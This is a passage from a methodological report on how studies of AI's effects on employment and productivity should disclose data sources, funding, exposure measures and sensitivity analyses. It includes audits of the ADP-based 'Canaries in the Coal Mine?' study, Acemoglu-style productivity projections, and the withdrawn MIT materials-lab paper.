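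Researchers outside the Stanford team have also had access to ADP's records, though access seems to depend on relationships with the company. Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2019) thank ADP for access in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*. One of the people they thank by name, Ahu Yildirmaz, later co-wrote a study of wage cuts based on the same kind of records. A published procedure for getting access, with a price and a waiting time, would come closer to what the AEA asks for.

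AEA deposits also show that payroll studies can share a good deal. Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021) deposited code and public data for "Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments" and described the source of the payroll data only as the largest US payroll processor. Cajner and colleagues' code for *The Importance of Blended Data* (2023) comes with a note that the underlying data are confidential. DeFusco, Enriquez and Yellen's (2024) deposit for *Wage Garnishment in the United States* refers to "a large payroll processor" in its summary but names ADP in another field on the same page. Studies of AI that use ADP records could share at least as much.

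### The materials laboratory

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a study set in the research laboratory of "a large U.S. firm" that he did not name. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025), the firm supposedly had more than 1,000 researchers, and the paper credited an AI tool with raising discoveries of new materials by 44%, patent filings by 39% and product innovations by 17%. Nature covered the findings. The acknowledgments named Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of MIT's best-known economists, and Toner-Rodgers submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics.

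Acemoglu and Autor then developed concerns and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On May 16, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT.

Privacy law and MIT's own policy prevent it from publishing the outcome of the review, so there is no official account of what was wrong. The Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* reports that the student appears to have invented the entire study. He told other students that the problem was essentially about data rights and that he had used a large company's data.

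Much of what this report has recommended so far would not have exposed the problem. Someone can write a task list, a capability assumption and a rater table for a study that never took place. Open code would have helped little. If someone invents a spreadsheet in which the AI teams find 44% more materials, correct code will reproduce the 44% every time. Posting the spreadsheet might have let a suspicious reader look for patterns that are too neat, but a careful forger can anticipate that check.

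Naming the firm, publicly or to one trusted person, would very probably have settled the question quickly, because someone could then have asked the firm whether the laboratory had taken part. Under the AEA's policy, the data editor would have learned the source before the paper was accepted, even if the public never did. Under the same policy, authors are also asked for the name of the ethics board and its approval number if the study needed approval, and someone else can confirm these details.

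Detail about the laboratory also helped. *AI, materials, and fraud, oh my*, a blog post about the paper, notes that the paper reported researchers' specialties spread fairly evenly over fields as far apart as biomaterials and metal alloys. Its author could think of only four companies that might fit, 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning, and none fitted well. An economist could easily have missed this. A vaguer description would have left nothing to notice, so a researcher who can't name a firm should describe it as fully as the contract allows.

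The other weakness was that journals ask for data only shortly before acceptance. The Quarterly Journal of Economics, which the AEA does not publish, had not accepted this paper, and all the attention came while it was a preprint that no journal had checked. A university is better placed to act at that stage. A supervisor could ask to see the data agreement and the raw files before a student posts a paper, and according to the Journal, MIT's economists have since discussed scrutinizing raw data.

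### Ways to check data that stay private

Aggregated data take the least work to share once a company has built the system, though somebody still has to review every release for privacy. As with the usage logs, readers can redo the calculations but can't check how the underlying data were sorted. Results for small groups are also unavailable. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that researchers in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use could get results only for groups of at least 100 users, which rules out many questions about one occupation in one region.

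Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble the real ones. They cost more, because a specialist has to build them and test that they don't leak anything about real people. They let outsiders check that the code runs, but they can't confirm a finding. In the earlier example, employment fell 6% in exposed jobs and 2% in others. If the company makes the synthetic file by shuffling each column separately, the link between exposure and employment disappears and the code shows no effect. If the company preserves the link, the code produces an estimated loss of about 4 points, but only because the company's staff built it into the data.

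A secure research center lets approved researchers work with the real records and checks what they take out. This is the strongest arrangement for testing whether a result is robust, because researchers can change any choice in the analysis, but it is also the most expensive. People who want to use the US Census Bureau's confidential records have to work at its headquarters or at a secure site, and most who get access are established researchers at prestigious institutions. A private company would have to agree to place its records in such a center, and it has little to gain by doing so.

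Alternatively, a third party can run the authors' code on the real data. The AEA asks authors whether they can give a private copy of the data to its data editor or to a designated replicator. This takes some staff time and usually requires a legal agreement. It catches coding errors and numbers that don't match the paper, but it doesn't catch invented data if the replicator gets the file from the author. The replicator should therefore run the code at the company or get the records directly from it.

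Written confirmation from the data owner takes even less work. In one page, the owner can state that it supplied the records to the authors and give the period and number of workers they cover. The confirmation doesn't show whether the analysis is right, and a dishonest author could forge it, so the editor should find the company's contact details independently instead of using an address from the author. I expect confirmation to be the most useful of these checks for the effort involved, at least for an unnamed firm, because it shows whether the data came from the firm, which open code can't do.

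Anthropic has tried a mixture of these approaches. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions, which Claude then answered for roughly 250,000 conversations per team. The teams received only group totals. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

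Anthropic described the pilot as slow and expensive, and nobody could read the conversations to see whether Claude had understood a question. The teams first tested their wording on WildChat, but people use WildChat more casually than Claude, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains, for example, that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one, however small, so the totals exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording was bad.

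Anthropic also removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the remaining groups in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how users got around safeguards, and told the researchers why. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which will give future researchers less detailed data.

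For research on jobs, the pilot's biggest gap is that it included no business or API customers. The teams also asked new questions rather than auditing the Economic Index. METR came closest to a replication, since its proposal resembled one of Anthropic's own studies of coding.

### Employers, funders and the owners of the data

The companies that hold the logs also sell the tools and employ many of the researchers. Tomlinson and colleagues disclose in one sentence that they all worked for Microsoft at the time. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI credits the work to its own economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming, and says the findings support its belief that access to AI should be a basic right. The usage figures may be sound, but readers should know that OpenAI produced them, sells the product, and drew this conclusion from them.

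Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) study the company that published their paper, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and that owns the data. They report that junior roles make up a smaller share of its technical hiring, and that by August interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. They suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the economy. A company that sells AI can gain from evidence that AI transforms work, even in unwelcome ways, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious. The finding on junior hiring therefore isn't necessarily more trustworthy for looking unflattering.

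Academics have ties to companies as well. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures businesses' use of AI. The dashboard mentions this in his biography, so readers who look only at the charts will miss it. Outside researchers may also receive company funding. The team behind Anthropic's *Economics* page funds external work, and Anthropic paid for the data runs in its pilot.

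The AEA already requires authors to file disclosure statements. For a study of AI and work, a useful one would cover:

- each author's employer while the work was under way, and any since
- funding, including free AI credits and free data
- shares in, or paid work for, companies that sell or measure AI
- who could review the paper before release, and what they could change or block
- what changes they asked for

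The last two items are less common than the others. Anthropic's appendix gives a fair example of both. It lists the company's review rights and reports that the company asked for some corrections to how the teams had described its method.

Dependence on the data is harder to declare than a financial interest. A researcher who needs next year's payroll extract has a reason to stay on good terms with its owner, even without receiving a salary, grant or shares. Researchers can at least state in the availability statement whether they expect to keep using the data and whether the owner can end their access.

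## Showing how far the result depends on the choices made

An outsider who has a study's code and data can rerun it with other choices, such as a different exposure measure or starting year. The effect of such changes is easiest to see in economy-wide projections, because the simplest ones multiply a few inputs together and anyone with a calculator can try different values.

### The projection formula

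Suppose that 20% of an economy's costs go on tasks that AI affects, and that AI makes those tasks 15% cheaper. Total costs fall by 20% × 15% = 3%, so the economy gets about 3% more out of the same resources. Economists call output per unit of all inputs combined total factor productivity (TFP). As a formula:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{share of output in affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving in those tasks}$$

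This is a simple version of the economist Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem. It works for small changes to existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery. It is also a poor guide if AI takes over most work, because the share on the right would change. In Korinek and Suh's growth model, for example, full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula to AI in a paper that he first circulated in April 2024. He split each factor in two. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, list his inputs:

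- Exposed tasks make up 19.9% of output. This figure rests on the scores in *GPTs are GPTs*.
- AI would be profitable for 23% of those tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision, which is a different technology from the language models behind the first figure.
- AI cuts labor costs by 27% in the tasks it affects, the average from two experiments.
- Labor makes up 57% of the cost of exposed tasks.

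AI therefore affects 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of output and makes it 0.27 × 0.57 = 15.4% cheaper. Multiplying these gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), puts the gain at no more than 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, since the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to about 0.55%. In an October 2026 interview, he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected when he wrote the paper, but said adoption in production was still slow.

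Acemoglu's formula gives a much larger gain with different inputs. Using invented numbers, if 50% of output is exposed to AI, AI is cost-effective for half of that, and the total cost of that half falls by 30%, the gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5%, more than ten times his figure. Much of the disagreement about how much AI will add to productivity is about these inputs.

### The same formula with other inputs

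Aghion and Bunel took low and high values from the literature for exposure (18.5% and 68%), the profitable share (23% and 80%), and the labor saving (27% and 40%). They kept Acemoglu's 57% for the remaining input. The low values give 0.07 percentage points a year, and the high values give 1.24.

Their headline figure of 0.68 points a year comes from a scenario they chose, with 60% exposure, a 50% profitable share and a 40% labor saving, although the abstract calls it a median estimate. The 40% labor saving is the top of their range. Using the midpoints of all three ranges would give about 0.43 points a year.

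Aghion and Bunel give a reason for each choice. They get the 50% profitable share by assuming that computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, and the 80% share by assuming a fall of 50% a year. Their 60% exposure figure comes from a study that rates workers' abilities instead of their tasks. That study doesn't give a share of output, so they assumed that the exposed share of output would be similar.

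The labor saving is more questionable. Acemoglu left out the GitHub Copilot experiment because its task was too narrow, and Aghion and Bunel put it back. If the saving were 15%, the low end of the range for workplace experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and nothing else changed, their headline estimate would drop from 0.68 to 0.26 percentage points a year.

An input can also be in the wrong units. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a gain of about 20% over ten years by multiplying 19.9% exposure, a 175% productivity boost and a 57% labor share. The formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who gets 175% more done in an hour spends 64% less time on each piece of work. With 64% in place of 175%, the gain is about 7%. The calculation also omits the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. Including Acemoglu's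 estimate of 23% would lower the gain to under 2%. Readers can check this because the paper prints the multiplication.

### One input, all inputs, and the value that flips the conclusion

Researchers usually test a projection by changing one input at a time. The table starts from Acemoglu's 0.7% projection and raises each input to Aghion and Bunel's high value while keeping the others unchanged.

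| Input raised | From | To | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7% |
| Output in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 68% | 2.4% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | | | 12.4% |

Changing one input at a time is a good way to see which inputs matter. The labor saving, which most workplace experiments study, has the smallest effect here because its range is the narrowest. But the separate changes badly understate how uncertain the total is. Raising each input separately adds a total of 3.8 points, while raising all three together adds 11.7, because the inputs multiply.

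Changing all the inputs together has its own problem, because each end of the range assumes that every input is at its extreme. That would be very unlikely if the inputs were unrelated, but they are probably related, since cheaper and more capable AI would raise the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving all at once. A careful study would state which combinations are plausible and why.

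A conclusion can be tested by working out which input values would reverse it. Suppose the conclusion is that AI will add less than half a point a year, or 5% over ten years. With Acemoglu's other inputs, even 100% profitability gives only 3.1%, and 100% exposure gives 3.5%. Changing any one input can't reverse his conclusion, so a critic has to dispute at least two. If the critic accepts Aghion and Bunel's 50% profitable share and 40% saving, the conclusion reverses when exposed tasks reach 44% of output, which is between Acemoglu's 20% and Aghion and Bunel's 60%.

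Readers need this figure most because it turns a dispute over the total into a question about one input, which evidence can help to answer. Here the question is whether AI can speed up more than 44% of the economy's work. The scores behind Acemoglu's 20% were based on the AI of 2023. Changing all the inputs together is the next most useful test because it shows the size of the uncertainty. A table that changes one input at a time is the easiest to produce and the least informative by itself.

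### Ranges that come with reasons

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies, which gave a range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The low end is the rise in US productivity growth during the computer and internet boom, from 1.4% to 2.2% a year. The high end is the rise in Europe when factories adopted electricity, from 1.8% to 3.1%. Because each end comes from a specific precedent, readers can use the low end if they think AI will spread as computers did, or ignore the range if they reject both comparisons.

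A range is much harder to use without the reasons behind it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. "Up to" leaves it unclear whether a gain of 0.2 points would surprise them. They do explain that uneven gains could hold down the total, because if some industries improve much faster than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of the economy. They find this effect small when buyers switch easily between industries' products or when workers and capital can move freely.

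*Miracle or Myth?*, an earlier OECD paper by the same three economists, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, which it equates to 0.4 to 0.9 points for labor productivity (output per hour). The 0.9 figures in the two papers therefore measure different quantities. Researchers need to name the quantity every time they give a number.

Sometimes a revision reveals an assumption that nobody had listed. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year to US labor productivity growth, in effect assuming that Claude always succeeds. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published new measures of how people use Claude, including how often it succeeds at a task. According to The Decoder, counting failures cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic figures, and contrasts them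 with the Congressional Budget Office's assumption of about 0.1 points a year for TFP.

The disclosure for a projection can be short. The study here is invented:

> We project that AI will add 0.21 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, with a range of 0.08 to 0.50. Exposed tasks make up 40% of output (30% if workers have only a chat assistant, 55% if it connects to company records). AI is profitable in 50% of them (35% if AI costs fall 10% a year, 70% if they fall 40%). It cuts labor costs in those tasks by 18% (13% to 23%, corresponding to the productivity gains of 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments). Labor makes up 57% of costs. The low end of the range combines all the low values, and the high end combines all the high values. With the other inputs at their central values, the gain would reach half a point a year only if 97% of output were exposed. We leave out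 new products and faster research.

### The payroll study of young workers

A study of measured employment involves as many choices as an estimate from a four-number formula. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows full-time employees of firms that stayed with the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by their half-credit score from *GPTs are GPTs*, using GPT-4's ratings, and compares employment in the groups by age.

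Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The shortfall comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures did not rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and say they don't estimate what AI caused.

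The headline figure has grown with each version, from 13% with data to July 2025 to 16% with data to September 2025 and then 19%. The third figure isn't comparable with the first two, because they came from a regression that allowed for shocks to each firm and it is the simple comparison above. By the simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has since widened by four points, not six. Readers can work this out because the latest version also applies the new method to the earlier period, as every revised study should.

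Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to choose an exposure measure, an age band, a starting month and a dividing line between the third and fourth groups even for their simple comparison. They prefer it partly on the grounds that it needs no modeling choices, which overstates its advantage.

The switch also moved attention away from an estimate that had weakened. For the new version, the team extended the data, improved the crosswalk between ADP's job codes and the exposure scores, and filled in missing job codes from workers' own histories. Codes had been missing for roughly 30% of the sample. An appendix repeats the August 2025 regression with the same sample rules. The decline for the most exposed group shrinks from 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) to 5.3 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26, against 0.02 before). The estimate for the second most exposed group held up, at 12.8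 log points against 10.5 before.

With looser rules on which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed group is a significant 6.8, so the result remains but now depends on how the researchers filter firms. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much AI caused.

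### Their own checks

The paper's main robustness tables compare employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, using twelve combinations of sample and controls. A control is a variable that the regression holds constant, so that it compares occupations that are alike in that respect. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which growth in the most exposed occupations fell behind.

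| Controls | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote work | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Including education changes the estimate far more than any other choice in the table. The eight estimates without it average 17.6 points, and the four with it average 7.0. Of those four, only one, at 9.1 points, is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. The choice of sample hardly changes the average.

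Whether to control for education is a judgment that the data can't settle. If graduates' jobs weakened for reasons other than AI, such as poorer schooling in the pandemic, the control is right and the smaller estimates are better. But AI is probably best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in formal education. If so, the control removes part of the effect being studied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues usefully treat the two sets of estimates as the ends of a range and say what a reader would have to believe to prefer each.

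They also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do the work from those where they mostly work with it. Among young workers, employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of the first kind of use, but there was no significant decline for the second. This is better evidence that AI played a role than the controls are, since it's hard to see why the effects of interest rates or remote work would follow that distinction. But it depends on Claude having sorted the conversations correctly.

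### The replies

One objection is that the decline started too early. Iscenko and Millet found this in job adverts, and Brookings reports that Frank and colleagues (2026) found much the same. The payroll data also show movement before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, but they have since lost about 30. About 13 of those 30 points were lost by November 2022, which returned the gap to roughly its 2018–2019 level, and the other 17 have been lost since.

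The result therefore depends heavily on the starting month. A study that began in mid-2020 would report a gap almost twice as large as one that began in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline were only the pandemic boom unwinding, it should have stopped once the gap was back to normal, but it continued for more than three years. This seems a fair reply to the pandemic explanation, though it doesn't show that AI caused the later decline.

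The paper's answer on interest rates is less secure. The control in the table barely changes the result, but it is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, whose effects came mostly through industries that make goods. The paper acknowledges that the control may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap's continued growth after rates peaked is stronger evidence.

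Other data sources show a smaller effect or none. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations fits the payroll study for the workforce as a whole, since neither shows widespread job losses. For young people, unemployment by occupation may be a poor measure. The government survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it can't assign an occupation to a graduate who is still looking for a first job. If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people it affects would have no exposure score.

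Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP sample more closely with the American Community Survey, a much larger Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval from 5.5 behind to 1.1 ahead. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points). In education, health and public administration, the survey shows the opposite of the ADP sample, with exposed occupations doing 24.5 points better. Part of the mismatch comes from changes the Census Bureau made to its population weights in 2024. Even so, the 19% applies to ADP's clients, not to the whole country. A Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), though, finds a pattern in the same direction in government records.

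Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job adverts collected by the company Revelio Labs, they found that the link between AI exposure and the decline largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP data and found the reverse: the link with AI exposure remained and the link with remote work disappeared. An appendix attributes the difference to the samples, on the grounds that the specifications are identical. But according to the main text, the two analyses also define seniority differently. Revelio uses a person's role and the ADP version uses age, so a 40-year-old who changes career is junior only in the Revelio data.

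The result also depends on the reference year. In the repeat analysis, the estimated effect of AI exposure on the junior share of hiring in 2025 is −1.52 percentage points, measured against 2019. On the same basis, the estimate for 2018 is −0.59, nearly as large as the −0.64 for 2022. Measured against 2018, the 2025 effect would be −0.93. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a good reason to use 2019, because Lambert and Schindler chose it, but it seems to have been an unusually good year for junior hiring in these occupations.

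The Danish study measures employers' use of AI instead of exposure. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about whether their employers encourage AI use, and matched the answers to government records. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) summarizes their finding as small effects of chatbot adoption on earnings and hours. Chandar (2025) reports in *AI and Labor Markets* that the September 2025 version of the study found no difference in entry-level hiring between firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who identified US adopters from their job adverts and did find less junior hiring. Those adopters already differed somewhat from other firms before they adopted AI.

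He suggests three possible reasons for the conflict: labor markets differ between the two countries, the studies measured adoption differently, or they used different statistical methods. Timing could be a fourth, because the Danish data end in 2024 and the gap in the payroll data has widened since. The Danish result deserves weight because comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is closer to the question people care about than comparing occupations. The Stanford team can't run the same test, because ADP hides its clients' names, so nobody can match them to records of AI adoption.

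### What a reader needs to judge the dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to five choices. Any study of AI and employment should disclose them together, near its main result.

| Disclosure | In the payroll study | Where a critic or rival differs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Young workers in less exposed occupations | Denmark: firms that have not adopted AI |
| Trends before 2022 | Monthly from 2018, with a boom and a reversal in the pandemic | Job adverts: decline began before ChatGPT |
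| Exposure measure | Half-credit scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, plus five alternatives | Denmark: workers' reports of what their employers encourage |
| Controls | Interest rates, education and remote work, with every result shown | Lambert and Schindler: remote work removes most of the link |
| Data source | Payrolls of ADP clients, which are mostly larger firms | Household surveys; online profiles and job adverts; Danish government records |

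By this standard the payroll study is unusually open. Its abstract mentions the effect of the education control, the earlier trends and the weaker pattern in national surveys. But outside access is limited, and not only because the data are private. The code is available only on request, and readers have to email the lab for earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). The lab should post every version, since the debate is partly about how the estimates changed between them.

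### Running every reasonable version

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every decision they made in a study, write down every option they could have defended, run the study with every combination, and report all the results. The table of twelve estimates is a small multiverse, with two samples and six sets of controls. Adding the study's six exposure measures would make 72 combinations, and a choice of two starting months would make 144. A computer can run these overnight, and most of the work is deciding which options to include.

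The results are most useful when researchers group them by choice, as with the education control above, so that readers can see which choices cause the spread. The share of combinations that support a finding depends on which options the team tries, so it isn't the probability that the finding is true. In the table, eight of twelve estimates are significant at the 1% level, but that share would have fallen, without any new evidence, if the team had tried two more controls for education. All the options should answer the same question. A regression on unemployment belongs in a separate analysis, because unemployment and employment can move differently.

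A multiverse analysis can't reveal a mistake shared by every version. All twelve estimates use ADP records and the same exposure scores, so they can't show what the result would be with a national sample or a different definition of exposure.

### Why the exposure measure belongs in it

Researchers often treat the exposure measure as data and leave it out of their sensitivity tests. It would be safer to vary it like any other choice, because several measures are in wide use, they disagree, and nobody knows which is right. The sources Aghion and Bunel collected put the exposed share of tasks at 18.5% in advanced countries, 60% in the United States and 68% in the United Kingdom. Differences between those economies could not explain a gap that large. The low figure comes from rating tasks and the two high ones from rating abilities.

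*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reviews the criticism that exposure measures that average task scores ignore how tasks depend on each other, so two occupations with the same average could fare very differently. It also cites Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), who found large gaps between exposure and observed use, so an index of exposure and an index of use would put some occupations in different groups. Findings also depend on which AI model rated the tasks, as the British job-advert results showed.

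Chandar is more confident in the measures. He points out that the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* correlate very highly with how people used Microsoft Copilot, and that random scores would not predict changes in employment. The first argument is good. The second shows only that the scores measure something, which could be desk work in general, as Rai suspects.

In the payroll study, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% with each of five alternative measures of exposure, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of scores. But one of the five, which rates how suitable work is for machine learning, dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Since it gives nearly the same result, the measures probably have something broader in common than exposure to chatbots. A useful multiverse analysis would therefore include measures that differ on which occupations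 are exposed, and a measure of desk work that makes no reference to AI.

Only people with access to the payroll records can run that test. When a study uses private data, the practical solution is for its authors to run the combinations themselves and publish one row for each, listing the exposure measure, sample, starting month, controls, estimate and standard error. An outsider who disagrees with a choice can then sort the file and read off the result without seeing any worker's record.

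## Checking a published study: two worked audits

The disclosures described so far fit on one sheet, which a reader can fill in for any study of AI and work.

| Item | Disclosed | Partly disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Text and equation agree on the outcome, unit, dates and comparison group | The equation is there, but the text describes something else | Only a headline number |
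| Task taxonomy | Name, version, weights, crosswalk and dropped occupations | Name without the version, or unexplained losses | No task or occupation list |
| Capability assumption | What AI can do, how well, how fast and on what date | Some of these | "Current AI" or nothing |
| Tool list | Models, software and connections, with versions | Product names only | Nothing |
| Ratings | Who or what rated, full instructions, rate of agreement | Some of these | Scores with no account of their origin |
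| Data and code | Both in a permanent repository, or a stated way to apply | One of them, or both in a place that may vanish | Neither |
| Sensitivity analysis | Results under other exposure measures, controls and dates | Some main choices untested | One estimate |
| Funding | Funders, employers, financial stakes, and who could change the paper | Some of these | Nothing |

A study that reuses someone else's scores can still earn the top mark if it names the exact version and the original researchers disclosed the rest. Adding up the marks makes little sense, since one missing item can matter more than seven complete ones, and a study can do well on every row and still be wrong. It is more useful to ask whether an outsider could fill each gap with public files, time and money, because a gap that can be filled this way only slows the check, while any other gap stops it.

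### An index in four stages

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) linked AI models' ratings of tasks to US survey data on jobs. This audit covers the November 2026 version, which added Tyler Boes as an author. In July 2025, Dominski and Lee reported that more exposed occupations had lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. But with new ratings and later data, all three find no significant change in total employment or unemployment, and slightly longer hours.

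The index gives each occupation a score at four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents. They built it as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each of 19,281 O\*NET tasks into subtasks, usually five or six, and estimated each subtask's share of the time.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated every subtask at every stage. They estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask alone to a professional standard, and whether people keep an advantage at it.
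3. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 100 and averaged the three models' scores. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the share of its workers who report doing each one.

They print the full prompts and one task with all its ratings, so a reader can follow the arithmetic. The task is preparing a tax return, and these are Claude's ratings at the agent stage:

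| Subtask | Share of time | Time saved | AI can do it alone | People keep an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes | No |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Enter data into tax software | 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No | Yes |
| Authorize submission | 8% | 35% | No | Yes |

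Weighted by time, AI saves 55.1% ($A$), can do 80% of the work alone ($B$), and leaves people an advantage in 20% ($C$). The task's score is

$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3} = \frac{55.1 + 80 + 80}{3} = 71.7$$

At the reasoning-model stage, the same task scored 42.7. Time saved rose by 7 points between the two stages, but Claude changed its answer on four subtasks from "AI can't do this alone" to "AI can". Those four answers account for about 27 points of the 29-point increase in the score, so the increase for this task depends heavily on how much weight yes-or-no answers get.

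The job data come from the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. The study compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 across 451 occupations, controlling for the make-up of each occupation's workforce. It measured exposure by how much an occupation's score rose from the first stage to the last. For each standard deviation of that rise (about 12 points), the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to other occupations. The same comparison over three-year periods that ended before ChatGPT's release shows almost no gap.

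| Item | Mark | What an outsider can recompute today |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Disclosed | Whether the totals fit together: workers under 30 are a quarter of employment, so an 8% fall among them implies about 2% overall, close to the printed 1.9% |
| Task taxonomy | Partly | The occupation scores, after working out which O\*NET version they used |
| Capability assumption | Disclosed | New ratings from the four stage descriptions, or from a fifth that the outsider adds |
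| Tool list | Partly | Little, since each stage has example systems but no fixed set of software and connections |
| Ratings | Disclosed | All the ratings, for about $520 in AI charges, with similar but not identical results |
| Data and code | Partly | The job figures from public survey files, and the regressions from the printed equations |
| Sensitivity analysis | Disclosed | The main result with other published exposure scores |
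| Funding | Disclosed | Nothing; Lee names the Notre Dame Ethics Initiative as a funder, and no company owned the job data |

The task row falls short on a small point. The researchers call their source the "O\*NET 2019 database", but 2019 is the year of the occupation codes, and O\*NET has released many versions since. They probably used version 28.2, which has exactly 19,281 tasks. They also give two occupation counts for the same tasks, 879 and 923. The 44 occupations missing from the smaller count may lack the survey ratings used as weights, which an outsider could check in an afternoon.

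The crosswalk is much better documented. The paper describes each conversion from O\*NET to the survey's codes, lists the 22 codes with no score, and counts how many survey codes combine several occupations. It also repeats the analysis on a second set of codes, which gives a fall of about 7% among young workers instead of 8%.

The models' scores differ in level, as Yin and colleagues also found, but the models rank tasks similarly. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged 27 at the agent stage, compared with 41 to 47 for the other three. The researchers left it out and disclosed this. They checked the ratings against other models, repeat runs and a survey of AI use, but not against people's ratings of the same subtasks.

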